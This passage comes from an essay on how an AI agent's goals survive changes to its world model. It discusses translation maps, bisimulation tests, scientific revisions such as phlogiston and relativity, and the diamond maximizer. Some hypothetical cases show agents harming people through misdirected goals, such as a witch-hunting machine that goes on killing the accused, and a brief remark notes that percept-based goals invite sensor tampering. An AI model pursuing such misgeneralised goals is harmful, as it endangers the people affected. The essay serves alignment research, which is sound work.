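A tolerance for small probabilities doesn't help in the corridor, because the moves of deterministic models either match completely or not at all. Another option is to compare the models over a limited number of steps. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) combines a step limit with a tolerance, and compares a padlock that nobody can open with one that an attacker can open by guessing the PIN. If there are N possible PINs and the attacker has already ruled out i of them, the next guess succeeds with probability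 1/(N − i). Each wrong guess makes the next one more likely to succeed, so a comparison over more steps needs a larger tolerance.

Starting from the left end, the two corridors agree for any two moves. If a corridor of 1,000 squares gains one, the two versions agree for the first 998 moves, so the revision would pass a test limited to 500 moves. But an agent that wants to reach the right end needs more than 500 moves, and the test doesn't cover the later moves, where the models differ.

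A tight match also conflicts with learning. In the old model, moving right three times from the left end earns a utility of 1, but in the new model it earns 0. The agent needs to learn this, or it will stop one square short. A requirement strict enough to keep the value of every plan nearly unchanged would prevent the agent from learning that some of its plans don't work.

De Blanc's total also does not depend on how much utility is at stake. Suppose two models of the vessel differ only in the chance that heating bursts it, which is one in a million in the old model and one in a thousand in the new. If φ and φ⁻¹ map every state to itself, this difference adds about 0.007 to the total, roughly a thousandth of the corridor's 6.9. It would add the same amount whether a burst reduced utility by 100 units or 100 million.

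### Limits of the method

De Blanc acknowledges that the method is preliminary. It applies only to models with finitely many states, it is too slow for large ones, and he tried it on only this example. Hill climbing found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves even though better pairs exist. This matters more than in an ordinary prediction problem because φ determines what the agent wants. An agent that settles on a poor map may pursue the wrong goal even if its new model is perfectly accurate.

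He also leaves open how to handle continuous models, models whose time steps differ in length, and larger models with internal structure that a search could exploit. He suggests that it may be a mistake to separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state of the world. A designer could instead give the agent a single large model, specify utilities for some of its states and have the agent generalise to the rest. The agent would then no longer need to translate between models, but would still need a rule for generalising.

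One critic doubts that an agent should have to construct φ at all. He argues that almost any evidence strong enough to make the agent change models would also suggest how the states correspond. Special relativity, for example, placed a limit on relative velocities and also showed how to combine them. The corridor fits this argument less well, because an agent that walks right three times without reaching the end learns that there is another square, but not which of the five is the extra one.

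### Smooth goals and staircases

The same critic's main objection is that U∘φ probably isn't the goal the agent should have, even if φ is correct. Suppose the old model has ten positions on a line, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each is its number. The new model has 100 positions, and φ divides the new number by ten and rounds down. Positions 0 to 9 then all have a utility of 0, positions 10 to 19 a utility of 1, and so on. Utility now rises only at every tenth step, whereas in the old model it rose at every step. If each step subtracts 0.05 from the agent's utility, the agent walks to position 90 and stops, although going on to 99 would presumably be better by the original standard.

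The critic would rather choose a new utility function U′ that is plausible in itself and agrees with the old one on average. The designer first specifies a prior that gives more weight to more plausible utility functions. The agent then picks the highest-weighted U′ whose average over all new positions that translate to x equals U(x). On the line, U′(y) = (y − 4.5)/10 meets this condition and rises steadily. The critic's own suggestion of y/10 is 0.45 too high on average, but adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the agent's choices.

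The prior would come from meta-preferences, the critic's term for preferences about what one's goals should be like. They might favour utility functions that give similar values to states a few actions apart, that respect symmetries of the model, or that a short, fast program can compute. He thinks designers have to supply these meta-preferences. If an agent is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers a second, its original utility function may not settle how cautious it should be about the new one.

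A reader replied that φ is random, so U∘φ averages utility over old states and needn't jump. De Blanc's corridor example supports this. If the old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the reported φ would give the new squares utilities of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, which is a reasonable interpolation.

But this smoothing depends on what the sensor can detect. The old interior squares give the same reading, so φ can spread the new middle square over both of them without increasing the sensor terms. If the sensor on the line distinguished all ten old positions, any such spreading would raise D(A₁‖A₀φ), and this term would favour a φ closer to the staircase. De Blanc's total doesn't refer to the goal, so it neither rewards a smooth goal nor determines whether new states that behave alike should differ in value.

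## Scientific revisions that contradict the earlier model

The agent in the corridor believed there were four squares and found five, and that small contradiction ruled out an exact simulation in either direction. Scientific theories can contradict their predecessors much more deeply, since a new theory may deny something the old one treated as a law, or deny that the objects it described exist at all. The result of a simulation test depends on the labels, so each case below requires fixing the labels before asking which model simulates which.

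### Atoms that turn into other atoms

In nineteenth-century chemistry, atoms were indivisible and a reaction could only rearrange them, so the number of carbon atoms in a sealed vessel could not change. In the nuclear model, a carbon atom is one with six protons in its nucleus, and nuclei can change. A nitrogen nucleus that absorbs a neutron can eject a proton and become carbon-14, which is unstable and decays back into nitrogen. A sealed vessel of nitrogen can therefore gain carbon atoms and later lose them.

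Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, classes the move from atoms to subatomic particles as a change in granularity, meaning that the new model describes the same environment in finer detail. The nuclear model does add detail about what atoms are made of, but it also contradicts the old model, because the number of carbon atoms is no longer fixed.

Suppose the labels are the numbers of atoms of each element in a sealed vessel. The agent can heat the vessel, leave it alone or put it next to a neutron source. In the old model, the neutron source has no effect. The new model simulates the old one, because nuclear events happen by chance and any given nucleus may stay unchanged, but the old model doesn't simulate the new one, because no move in the old model changes the number of carbon atoms.

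The second result means very little in practice. A gram of carbon from living matter contains about 60 billion atoms of carbon-14, of which about 14 decay every minute. The chance that none decays is about one in a million for a given minute and less than 1 in 10³⁵⁰ for an hour. The history in which the carbon count never changes is still possible in the new model, but it is too unlikely for any sensible plan to rely on.

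Suppose the agent's goal is never to let the carbon count fall. Every policy guaranteed this in the old model, but no policy does in the new one if the vessel contains carbon-14, because a carbon-14 atom can decay even if the agent leaves the vessel alone.

A goal of maximizing the carbon in the vessel changes in the opposite way. It had no effect in the old model, because every policy gave the same amount. In the new model, it gives the agent a reason to irradiate nitrogen. The natural translation is to count nuclei with six protons, but the designer may not want to count radioactive carbon, and she had no reason to decide this under the old model.

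Coarser labels can remove the conflict. Suppose the agent has no neutron source, so decay is the only nuclear event in the new model, and the label is the weight of carbon to the nearest microgram. If a sample starts at exactly one gram, its carbon-14 weighs about a millionth of a microgram in total. The label therefore never changes in either model, and each model simulates the other.

### Adding speeds

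A ship leaves a station at 0.6c, where c is the speed of light, and fires a probe forwards at 0.6c relative to itself. In Newtonian physics the station measures the probe's speed as 1.2c. In special relativity, speeds u and v in the same direction combine as

w = (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²)

so the station measures 1.2c/1.36, or about 0.88c. However many times one repeats the process, the speed never reaches c.

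If the labels are the speeds the station measures, neither model simulates the other, because both are deterministic and the same actions produce different readings. The new model also has no states for speeds above c.

Suppose the agent's goal is to get a probe to a beacon four light years away within three and a half years. In the old model, a probe travelling at 1.2c arrives after 3.3 years. In the new model, the journey takes about 4.5 years by the station's clock, and no plan can bring it below four. But a clock on the probe records about 2.1 years, because moving clocks run slow. "Within three and a half years" therefore has at least two meanings in the new model, where it had one in the old. The goal is impossible by the station's clock, but the 4.5-year journey already meets it by the probe's clock. Armstrong calls this kind of ambiguity splintering.

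Mass also becomes more than one quantity in the new model. If two one-kilogram lumps collide head-on at 0.6c and stick together, the old model predicts a lump of two kilograms, but the new model predicts a rest mass of two and a half kilograms, because the lumps' kinetic energy contributes to it. An agent told to keep total mass constant could add up the rest masses of the separate pieces, which the collision changes, or it could use the total energy divided by c², which stays at two and a half kilograms throughout. Under the old model, the agent had no reason to distinguish these quantities.

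Rounding the speeds only postpones the disagreement. Suppose the agent speeds up in steps of 100 metres per second, each measured relative to its velocity just before the step, and its speedometer reads to the nearest metre per second. The two models predict the same readings for the first 5,127 steps, when the ship reaches over 500 kilometres per second. They predict different readings for the next step, so the rounded labels also fail the test.

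The result changes if the label is coarser still, showing only whether the ship is moving away from the station, standing still or moving towards it, and the agent can only add or subtract 0.6c. States in the two models with the same net number of forward steps then always show the same direction. Pairing them gives a bisimulation, and a goal of coming to rest relative to the station carries over perfectly. But this depends on the actions as well as the labels. If the agent can also subtract 0.9c, then adding 0.6c twice and subtracting 0.9c leaves the ship moving away from the station at 0.3c in the old model and towards it at about 0.09c in the new one.

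### Phlogiston

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston, which escapes during burning. They thought a metal was a combination of phlogiston and a powdery calx. Heating the metal in air drove off the phlogiston and left the calx, while heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, restored the metal. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory eliminates phlogiston and reverses this account. A heated metal takes up oxygen from the air, a calx is a compound of the two, and charcoal restores the metal by removing the oxygen.

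Suppose the labels show only whether the sample is a shiny metal or a powder, and the agent can heat it in air or with charcoal. We can pair "contains phlogiston" in the old model with "free of oxygen" in the new one, and "has lost its phlogiston" with "combined with oxygen". Paired states have the same label, and each action leads from paired states to paired states, so the two models are bisimilar even though phlogiston, the old model's central substance, doesn't exist in the new one.

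Weight changes the result. When 100 grams of tin burns completely, it leaves about 127 grams of calx. How the models compare depends on what the old one assumed about the weight of phlogiston:

- If phlogiston has a positive weight, the old model predicts that the calx is lighter than the metal, and neither model simulates the other.
- If its weight is left open, so that the calx may be heavier or lighter, the old model simulates the new one. The new model allows only one outcome, so it doesn't simulate the old one.
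- If phlogiston has a negative weight of exactly the right size, the models match again in both directions.

Some defenders of phlogiston suggested that it had negative weight. A chemist who kept adjusting the old model like this could make it pass the test for a long time, but each new kind of experiment would need another adjustment. The red calx of mercury, for example, turns back into metal when heated without charcoal, so a model in which only charcoal can supply the missing phlogiston would fail.

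Suppose an agent's goal is to keep as much phlogiston as possible in a storeroom. Read literally, the goal gives every state of the new model a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one plan over another. If the agent follows the pairing, it values materials that have not combined with oxygen and will stock the room with charcoal and metals, which would suit a designer who wanted fuel.

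The pairing can also give a much worse result. Phlogiston chemists explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar by supposing that the air had absorbed all the phlogiston it could hold. In the new model, this air is short of oxygen. If the goal included having phlogiston in the air, the translated goal would favour a room with too little oxygen to breathe.

### Goals about things that do not exist

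Pärnpuu calls a similar problem "warrantless goals". In one example, people who believe that witches cause disease build a machine to eradicate witches, and measure its success by how much disease remains. The machine kills people as effectively as it can, and eventually finds that this has no effect on disease. Pärnpuu points out that there is no obvious bridge from "witches cause diseases" to "bacteria and viruses cause diseases", and that it is unclear how the machine would discover that its whole model rests on a mistake.

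This machine has an advantage over the one that collects phlogiston, because its builders also specified a measure of success. Once it stops believing in witches, it can look for other ways to reduce disease. If they had specified only the number of witches, every state of the new model would satisfy the goal of having none. A goal of storing phlogiston has a similar problem, since no state would satisfy it. In both cases, all states have the same value, so the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

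The outcome could be worse if the builders had chosen the wrong label. Suppose both models label people who have been accused of witchcraft, and the utility function counts those labels. In the new model the accused have no special powers, which should end the goal, but they still have the label, so the machine goes on killing them.

### Comparing the cases

The table covers both the original choice of labels and the coarser or finer ones.

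| Revision | Labels | Old simulates new? | New simulates old? | What happens to the sample goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms to nuclei | Number of atoms of each element | No | Yes, but old histories may be extremely unlikely | No policy can guarantee that carbon is never lost |
| Atoms to nuclei, without a neutron source | Weight of carbon to the nearest microgram | Yes | Yes | The reading never falls |
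| Newtonian to relativistic motion | Exact speed | No | No | The deadline has two meanings, and one is impossible to meet |
| Newtonian to relativistic motion, with equal steps | Direction only | Yes | Yes | Coming to rest carries over |
| Phlogiston to oxygen | Metal or powder | Yes | Yes | The thing valued doesn't exist |
| Phlogiston to oxygen, positive weight | Appearance and weight | No | No | The thing valued doesn't exist |
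| Phlogiston to oxygen, weight left open | Appearance and weight | Yes | No | The thing valued doesn't exist |

The three phlogiston rows have different verdicts, but the goal has the same problem in each. The relativity rows are less discouraging, because the two theories agree closely at low speeds. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether such agreement means the new theory contains the old one.

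### Nagel's derivation

Nagel's chapter *The Reduction of Theories* (1961) opens with the decline of classical mechanics, which physicists had once expected to account for every process in nature. Nagel wanted to describe in general how one theory can absorb another. As Palacios explains in *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Nagel held that an old theory reduces to a new one when the old laws follow logically from the new ones. If the old theory uses terms that the new one lacks, the derivation also needs bridge laws to connect the two vocabularies. It may also need auxiliary assumptions about conditions such as the size of the region under study.

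Because logical derivation preserves truth, the old laws must be true if the new theory, the bridge laws and the auxiliary assumptions are all true. In terms of world models, the old model then allows every history that the new model allows under those conditions. This comes close to the old-simulates-new requirement and would protect avoidance in the same way. The bridge laws serve as a translation map, and Nagel thought that in any interesting case they would be hypotheses that experiments could test. An agent would therefore have to discover them by studying the world.

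Pärnpuu expects a change of model to be fairly easy to handle when a suitable bridge law exists, as in the molecular theory of heat. It is harder when many different physical states can produce the same higher-level state. Humans and chimpanzees can both feel pain, for instance, although their brains differ. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and some consider it an obstacle to Nagel's derivations, because no single physical property corresponds to pain.

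The variety of brain states that can count as pain may be less of an obstacle for transferring goals. A translation map runs from new states to old ones, so any number of new states can map to the old state "in pain". The agent still has to work out which brain states belong there, and that takes knowledge the old model may not contain.

### Feyerabend's objection

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Paul Feyerabend attacks Nagel's account using one of Nagel's own examples, the derivation of Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's physics. Under Galileo's law, a body near the ground falls with constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration increases slightly as the body falls, because it depends on the distance from the centre of the Earth. Feyerabend points out that the two claims are inconsistent, however small the height of the fall is relative to the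 Earth's radius. One can derive Galileo's law exactly only by adding a false premise about conditions near the ground.

For a fall of 100 metres, the inconsistency between Galileo's law and Newton's theory is tiny. Let h be the height and R the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres, and ignore air resistance and the Earth's rotation. In Newton's theory, acceleration is lower at the top than at the ground by a fraction of about 2h/R, or 31 parts in a million. If both calculations start from the acceleration at ground level, the fall takes 4.515 seconds under Galileo's law. Under Newton's theory it takes longer by a fraction of about 5h/6R, or 59 microseconds. At the moment Galileo's law predicts the body will land, Newton's theory predicts it will still be 2.6 millimetres above the ground.

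A slightly smaller constant in Galileo's law could make the total times agree, but the positions along the way would still differ. Both theories give 4.5 seconds for this drop when the stopwatch reads to a tenth of a second. But if the labels are exact times, both models are deterministic and neither simulates the other.

Feyerabend thinks we should expect new theories to contradict earlier ones. Theories go beyond the observations that support them, and every observation has a margin of error, so several theories that contradict each other can fit the same data. He also argues that new theories change the data. Astronomers now measure the brightness of stars quite differently than seventeenth-century astronomers did, and it would be absurd to reject the better measurements because they don't fit the earlier theory.

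Feyerabend criticizes the rule that a new theory must contain, or at least be consistent with, the theories already in use. This rule closely resembles a simulation requirement used as a veto, and one of his examples shows the harm it can do. The physicist Ernst Mach noticed that if matter consisted of perfectly elastic atoms, violations of the second law of thermodynamics ought to be possible. The established theory ruled out such violations, and Mach, as Feyerabend reads him, took this as a reason to distrust the atoms. By the same reasoning, an agent that refused any model with new possibilities would have rejected the statistical account of heat, in which the second law holds with overwhelming probability but not certainty.

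Feyerabend's second argument is that when one general theory replaces another, the new ontology completely replaces the old one, and even words for observable things change their meaning. The entry on *Paul Feyerabend* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to an idea of Wittgenstein's. The same observation sentence can express incompatible claims when people interpret it through different theories.

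This affects the choice of labels. Feyerabend defends the view that a sentence is an observation because of how it comes about, and that we can't infer its content from this. For example, we can't learn what voltage is by watching a voltmeter's needle move. Two models can therefore match on every needle position and still differ on what the needle measures. Raw readings are safe labels for a simulation test, but a goal is usually about the thing measured. In the examples above, "mass" and "time taken" looked like shared labels, but each had more than one meaning.

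Pärnpuu uses Feyerabend's argument about meaning to put the change from Newton to Einstein in the hardest class of problems, in which neither logical analysis nor more data can connect the old concepts to the new ones. That seems too pessimistic for this case. An agent that adopts relativity also learns how much each relativistic quantity differs from the Newtonian quantity of the same name, and at ordinary speeds the difference rarely matters. Nagel himself replied to Feyerabend's argument, and Palacios calls his criticism incisive.

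### Schaffner's corrected theory

Nagel later accepted that reductions involve approximation and said the auxiliary assumptions could include it. Kenneth Schaffner made the approximation explicit. In his account, as Palacios describes it, one derives a corrected version of the old theory from the new one. The corrected version must predict more accurately than the original in almost all cases, explain why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did, and be strongly analogous to the original.

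Under the corrected law for the falling body, acceleration decreases with height by a fraction of about 2h/R. This law follows from Newton's theory to a good approximation, and it shows that Galileo neglected height, which caused little error because his drops were short. Schaffner's own example comes from optics, where Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations to modify Fresnel's laws for the brightness of reflected and refracted light. The modified laws give predictions very close to Fresnel's.

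An agent could carry over a goal in the same way, from the old model to its corrected version and then to the new model. The second step is a derivation, but the first depends on the analogy between the old model and its corrected version, which critics consider too vague to define reduction precisely. The analogy is even less reliable for goals, because a utility function can assign very different values to two theories' nearly identical predictions. An agent that wants the body to land within 4.51524 seconds succeeds under Galileo's law but fails under the corrected one. A goal that rewards earlier landings smoothly would hardly change.

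Unlike Schaffner's account, an older proposal by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim doesn't require any connection between the theories. The new theory only has to explain every observation that the old one explained, and do so more systematically. Palacios objects that this doesn't justify continued use of the old theory, and says that when a reduction achieves nothing more, the new theory has replaced the old one. Her examples are phlogiston and caloric, the fluid that people once took heat to be. A comparison based only on labels has the same limitation. It shows that the two theories match on what we observe, but gives no reason to think that the old one described anything real.

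### Two directions of "reduces to"

Thomas Nickles argued in 1973 that no single account covers every reduction. He distinguished Nagel's kind, which explains one theory by another, from a second kind, which recovers an old theory by applying a limit or another mathematical operation to its successor. The second kind justifies the success of the old theory and can guide the search for a new one.

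The two kinds of reduction also run in opposite directions. Philosophers say Newtonian mechanics reduces to relativity, because relativity explains it, while physicists say relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics, because the relativistic equations turn into the Newtonian ones at low speeds. "Reduces to" is therefore as ambiguous as "refines", so a designer who requires one model to reduce to another has to say which direction she means.

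The limit in this example involves the Lorentz factor γ, which multiplies a body's Newtonian momentum to give the relativistic value. Palacios gives its expansion:

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

As v/c approaches zero, γ approaches 1 and relativistic momentum approaches the Newtonian value. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, the Newtonian value is too low by about five parts in a billion. At 0.6c the true momentum is 25 per cent higher than the Newtonian value, and at 0.88c it is more than twice as high.

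A physicist can correctly say that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics, even though neither model simulates the other. Their formulas agree exactly only in the limit as v/c goes to zero, and v/c is never zero for a moving body. Nickles also required the limiting operation to make physical sense. Treating v/c as negligible makes sense for slow bodies because it closely approximates their actual motion.

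The philosopher Joshua Rosaler has proposed a more modest kind of reduction, which suits agents better. In Palacios's summary of his view, reductions in physics usually hold between two models of a single system and depend partly on facts about where each theory succeeds. An agent that controls a satellite could then compare its old and new models of that satellite without first settling how Newton's theory relates to Einstein's in general.

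### Post's correspondence principle

Heinz Post made the strongest general case that new theories preserve what was good in earlier ones. In 1971, after examining about three centuries of physics and chemistry, he proposed a general correspondence principle, which says that an acceptable new theory should explain the well-confirmed part of its predecessor. Post offered it as a rule for finding new theories and also believed that scientists had followed it. He used it to argue against the view that successive theories are incommensurable.

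The principle fits the cases from mechanics well. Newton's theory accounts for Galileo's measurements, and relativity accounts for the success of Newtonian engineering. Nuclear physics explains why chemists never saw one element turn into another in a flask. Chemical reactions release a few electronvolts per atom, while typical nuclear reactions release about a million times as much. Anyone proposing a successor that couldn't recover these results would have a lot to explain.

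*Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle* (1991) examines how physicists used the correspondence principle to develop quantum mechanics, along with other historical cases. It concludes that the general version of the principle needs qualifying and applies only within a limited scope.

Post's principle protects only "well-confirmed" results. Nobody had ever observed a probe travelling at 1.2c, so relativity could rule out that possibility without losing any confirmed result, even though the agent's plan to reach the beacon depended on it. Goals often concern outcomes that nobody has yet brought about, and the principle gives those goals little protection.

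### Lost explanations and abandoned entities

Thomas Kuhn argued that new theories sometimes fail to explain things that their predecessors explained, and philosophers now call these failures Kuhn losses. Phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do by holding that all metals contain phlogiston. Chemists lost this explanation when they adopted the oxygen theory, and they had no good replacement until the twentieth century, when they could explain the resemblance by the shared electrons in metals.

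Feyerabend largely agreed with Kuhn that scientific progress isn't cumulative. He and Larry Laudan stressed that scientists could not have made important innovations if they had refused to accept such losses. Post's defenders can reply that the explanation of why metals are alike was never well confirmed, since phlogiston doesn't exist. This may be right, but chemists in the 1770s would have had to decide which parts of their theory were well confirmed without knowing which parts would survive.

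Laudan extended the point in 1981 with a list of theories that were successful in their day but whose central entities are absent from modern science. It includes the theories of phlogiston, caloric and the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. He argued that a theory's success is poor evidence that the things it describes exist. If he is right, a designer can't protect a goal from scientific revisions just by defining it in terms of the best theory available.

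The ether also shows that much of a theory can survive when physicists discard an entity it relied on. Fresnel thought of light as a vibration in the ether, but Maxwell's theory, even without the ether, yields laws closely related to Fresnel's. An agent whose goal is to reflect as much light as possible onto a solar panel can therefore keep almost the same plans, while one trying to keep the ether undisturbed can't, even though its old model made the same predictions about mirrors.

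### Where an approximation remains

In the cases from mechanics, the difference between the two theories vanishes as some ratio goes to zero. The ratio is h/R for the falling body and v/c for relativity. For atoms and nuclei, the old conservation law is accurate as long as only a tiny fraction of the nuclei change. Each of these revisions leaves a relation that holds approximately within a limited range, and one can calculate the error at any point in it. A goal that depends smoothly on the quantity in question should carry over well within that range.

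No such ratio connects phlogiston to oxygen. A sample doesn't gain phlogiston as its oxygen falls to zero. The two theories agree exactly about which things burn and which powders charcoal turns back into metal, but an agent can't use that agreement to work out how much phlogiston is in a room. The same holds for witches. In cases like these, someone has to ask why anybody wanted the goal achieved, and start again from that reason.

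Even where an approximation exists, an agent may not stay within the range where it is accurate. The Newtonian model is excellent for a ship travelling at a few kilometres per second. But an agent that wants to reach the beacon as soon as possible has a reason to go faster each time its engines improve, until it reaches speeds at which the old model's arrival times are badly wrong.

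## Why matching behaviour does not settle what a goal refers to

When the labels show only metal or powder, the phlogiston and oxygen theories match at every step, yet a goal about phlogiston has nothing to refer to in the oxygen theory. A thought experiment about diamonds shows that a goal about something that does exist, unlike phlogiston, can also lose its referent even when the models match perfectly.

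### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an unphysically large computer. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The agent's utility is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, over the whole history of the universe. This goal doesn't require anyone to explain human values to the agent, so any remaining difficulty must have another source.

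Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a companion article, simplifies the task further by assuming that the agent has unlimited computing power, that nothing in the world can interfere with its reasoning, and that it meets no other agents like itself. Even so, a designer can't simply give this goal to AIXI, because its hypotheses are programs that predict its sensor data. A program can predict a webcam's output perfectly without containing anything the designer could recognise as a carbon atom.

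Arbital therefore imagines a designer who knows about atoms but not about nuclei, and who makes every hypothesis readable. Her agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms. Each atom in a hypothesis has an element number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Counting diamond means counting the 6s whose list consists of exactly four other 6s.

The example needs two more assumptions. Classical physics couldn't explain everything that people had already observed, so the designer adds ad hoc rules to cover the gaps. Each universe also contains one computer that runs the agent, and a fixed rule converts the simulated light reaching its webcam into sensor data. AIXI-atomic then works like this:

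1. It gives each atomic universe a prior probability.
2. It updates these probabilities on what the webcam shows.
3. For each action, it counts the diamond that each universe would go on to contain, and averages the counts using the probabilities.
4. It takes the action with the highest average.

A problem arises when the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, which no universe of classical atoms produces directly. But such a universe could contain a computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. According to Arbital, this is probably the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the data. The computer would have to be enormous, since writing down the full quantum state of just 300 two-state particles can take about 10⁹⁰ numbers. But a prior that favours short descriptions doesn't penalise a hypothesis for the size of the machine it describes, and a short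 description can specify a very large one.

The agent now believes that everything it sees is a simulation and that the real atoms are outside, so it tries to maximise the amount of diamond out there. Suppose it has a press that can turn graphite into a one-carat diamond. The designer would count using the press as adding about 10²² carbon atoms with the right bonds, but the agent would count none, because it believes the press only changes some numbers in a computer's memory. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do instead, because it isn't obvious how any of the agent's actions could affect the outer universe.

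### The old model passes the test

Let the label be the webcam image and one step be one frame. Suppose the giant computer simulates the quantum universe exactly, and nothing else in the outer universe affects the webcam. We can then pair each state of the quantum model with every state of the atomic model in which the computer's memory represents that quantum state. Paired states show the same image, and each action leads to paired states with the same probabilities. The two models are therefore bisimilar, and any guarantee about what the webcam will show in one model also holds in the other.

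So the old and new models would meet a simulation requirement in either direction, even though the agent cares about the wrong universe. The old ontology could also match almost any other discovery. A universe of classical atoms can contain a computer running any program, so for any new model that a computer can simulate, some atomic universe reproduces that model's observations.

One might reply that AIXI-atomic fails only because its designer never let it believe in quantum physics. But suppose she does let it, and its utility function returns zero for every quantum universe because it finds no 6s there. Arbital points out that the agent then behaves just as before. To compare actions a and b, it computes

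Σₕ P(h)·[U(h, a) − U(h, b)]

where h ranges over the hypotheses. A hypothesis drops out of this sum if its probability is zero, but also if its utility is the same for every action. If the agent is certain of quantum physics except for a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the atomic universes that share the 10⁻²⁰ still decide everything it does. Believing the right model doesn't help until someone restates the goal in it.

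### Utility rebinding and the carbon-14 question

Most people who learned about nuclei would go on counting carbon atoms and bonds under their new descriptions. Arbital calls getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem, and reports that nobody has even a candidate formula. De Blanc's translation map might qualify as a rough one, however.

The nuclear model also leaves open whether radioactive carbon-14 should count towards the amount of diamond. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. According to the University of Alaska's *Radiocarbon Dating Basics*, about 99 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-12 and about 1 per cent is carbon-13, with traces of carbon-14.

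Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so every carbon isotope counts, but he could write it that way only because he already knew about neutrons. Which isotopes count affects what the agent does. Even "only carbon-12 counts" has two readings. If an atom and its four neighbours must all be carbon-12, about 95 per cent of the atoms in a natural diamond qualify (0.99⁵). If the neighbours can be any isotope, 99 per cent qualify. On either reading, the agent has a reason to use energy removing carbon-13, which would be pointless under Yudkowsky's definition.

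Few people care which isotopes a diamond contains, but Arbital compares the question to whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of deserving the concern we have for people. Someone who has only valued whole human minds learns that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, some of which chimpanzees share. Any restatement of "person" in those terms determines whether chimpanzees count, even if its author didn't mean to decide that.

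*Reward splintering for AI design* makes a similar point about people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. Suppose we decide that they don't have "true happiness". An AI system whose goal is to promote happiness could then freely sacrifice theirs to other goals, even though our decision may look like just a more accurate description of happiness. Learning more about amnesia may inform this decision, but we would still have to make it even if the old and new models matched perfectly.

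### A real diamond and a perfect fake

Isotopes differ in weight, so a better sensor could tell them apart. But two states can differ in value even when the agent can't observe any difference between them. Suppose a display case holds a stone that is either a real diamond or a fake that no sensor can detect. The agent can keep the stone or swap it for one of the other kind.

| State | Label | Keep leads to | Swap leads to | Value to the designer |
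|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (real) | diamond | r | f | 1 |
| f (fake) | diamond | f | r | 0 |

The label is always "diamond" whatever the agent does, so r and f are bisimilar, and merging bisimilar states to simplify the model produces a single state that both actions leave unchanged. A utility function can give this state only one value, which must be wrong by at least a half for one of the two stones. The agent also has no reason left to protect the real diamond, and would accept a swap if offered 0.01 units of utility.

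Keeping the two states separate isn't enough either. Suppose the old model is the one in the table, and the new model has states 1 and 2 with the same label and the same pattern of moves. Translating 1 as r and 2 as f matches the models perfectly, but so does the reverse. Both translations score zero, the best possible score, on de Blanc's measure, which by design depends only on the structure of the models. Yet they give the agent opposite goals. The designer could settle which translation to use by telling the agent which state the case was in on the first day, but she would need another source for that information, because she can't get it from the sensor or the structure of the models.

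A difference between two states may matter even if the agent could never observe it. The fake only has to fool the agent's sensors, and the designer may have better tests. People also care about differences they could never detect. Many would rather own an original painting than a flawless copy, even if they could never tell which one they had. That preference may be unreasonable, but a test that merges the two states disregards it without justification.

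### Matching rewards as well

The obvious repair is to compare rewards along with behaviour. The usual equivalence between states of a Markov decision process already does this. States s and t are equivalent only if, for every action x:

1. R(s, x) = R(t, x), where R is the reward.
2. For every class C of equivalent states, taking x in s is as likely to lead into C as taking x in t.

If the reward at each step is the value of the current stone, the first condition separates r from f immediately. There is also a graded version, which measures how far apart two states are:

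d(s, t) = maxₓ [ |R(s, x) − R(t, x)| + γ·W(s, t, x) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and W is the smallest average distance between the next states over all couplings of the two distributions. With γ = 0.9, both actions give d(r, f) = 1 + 0.9·d(r, f), so the distance is 10. The agent also gets 10 more in discounted reward from keeping a real diamond for ever than from keeping a fake.

This works well for simplifying a single model whose rewards are known. But when a designer compares an old model with a new one, the new model's rewards are what she is trying to find. If she leaves them out, the distance between the stones drops from 10 to 0. If she instead uses a translation map φ to set R_new(n, x) = R_old(φ(n), x), every new state n has the same reward as φ(n), so the first condition holds whichever φ she chose. Both of the opposite translations in the last example pass. If she works out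 the new rewards by some other method and uses the equivalence to check them, she has already solved the problem it was supposed to help with.

The circularity disappears if the reward arrives through a sensor, because both models then have to predict it. But this makes the goal about percepts, and de Blanc rejected such goals because they create opportunities for tampering.

### Bleggs and rubes

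Armstrong uses an example from Yudkowsky to show how much a perfect match can leave open. A factory handles rubes, which are red, smooth cubes that don't glow in the dark, and bleggs, which are blue, furred eggs that do. The old model records only colour and texture, and its reward R_red counts the red objects. The new model also records shape and whether an object glows.

In Armstrong's terms, a refactoring of the old reward R is a reward R\* on the new model that agrees with it on every old case:

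R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*))

for every new environment e\* that has an old counterpart q(e\*). Counting red objects is one refactoring, but so is counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, because on ordinary rubes and bleggs these features always go together. Any weighted sum of the four counts also works if the weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's examples, which an agent might learn in training, is

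R_cube + ½R_smooth + ½R_dark − R_red

with R_dark counting the objects that don't glow. The table applies several refactorings to objects the factory has never handled.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Equal weights | Armstrong's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rube with fur | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
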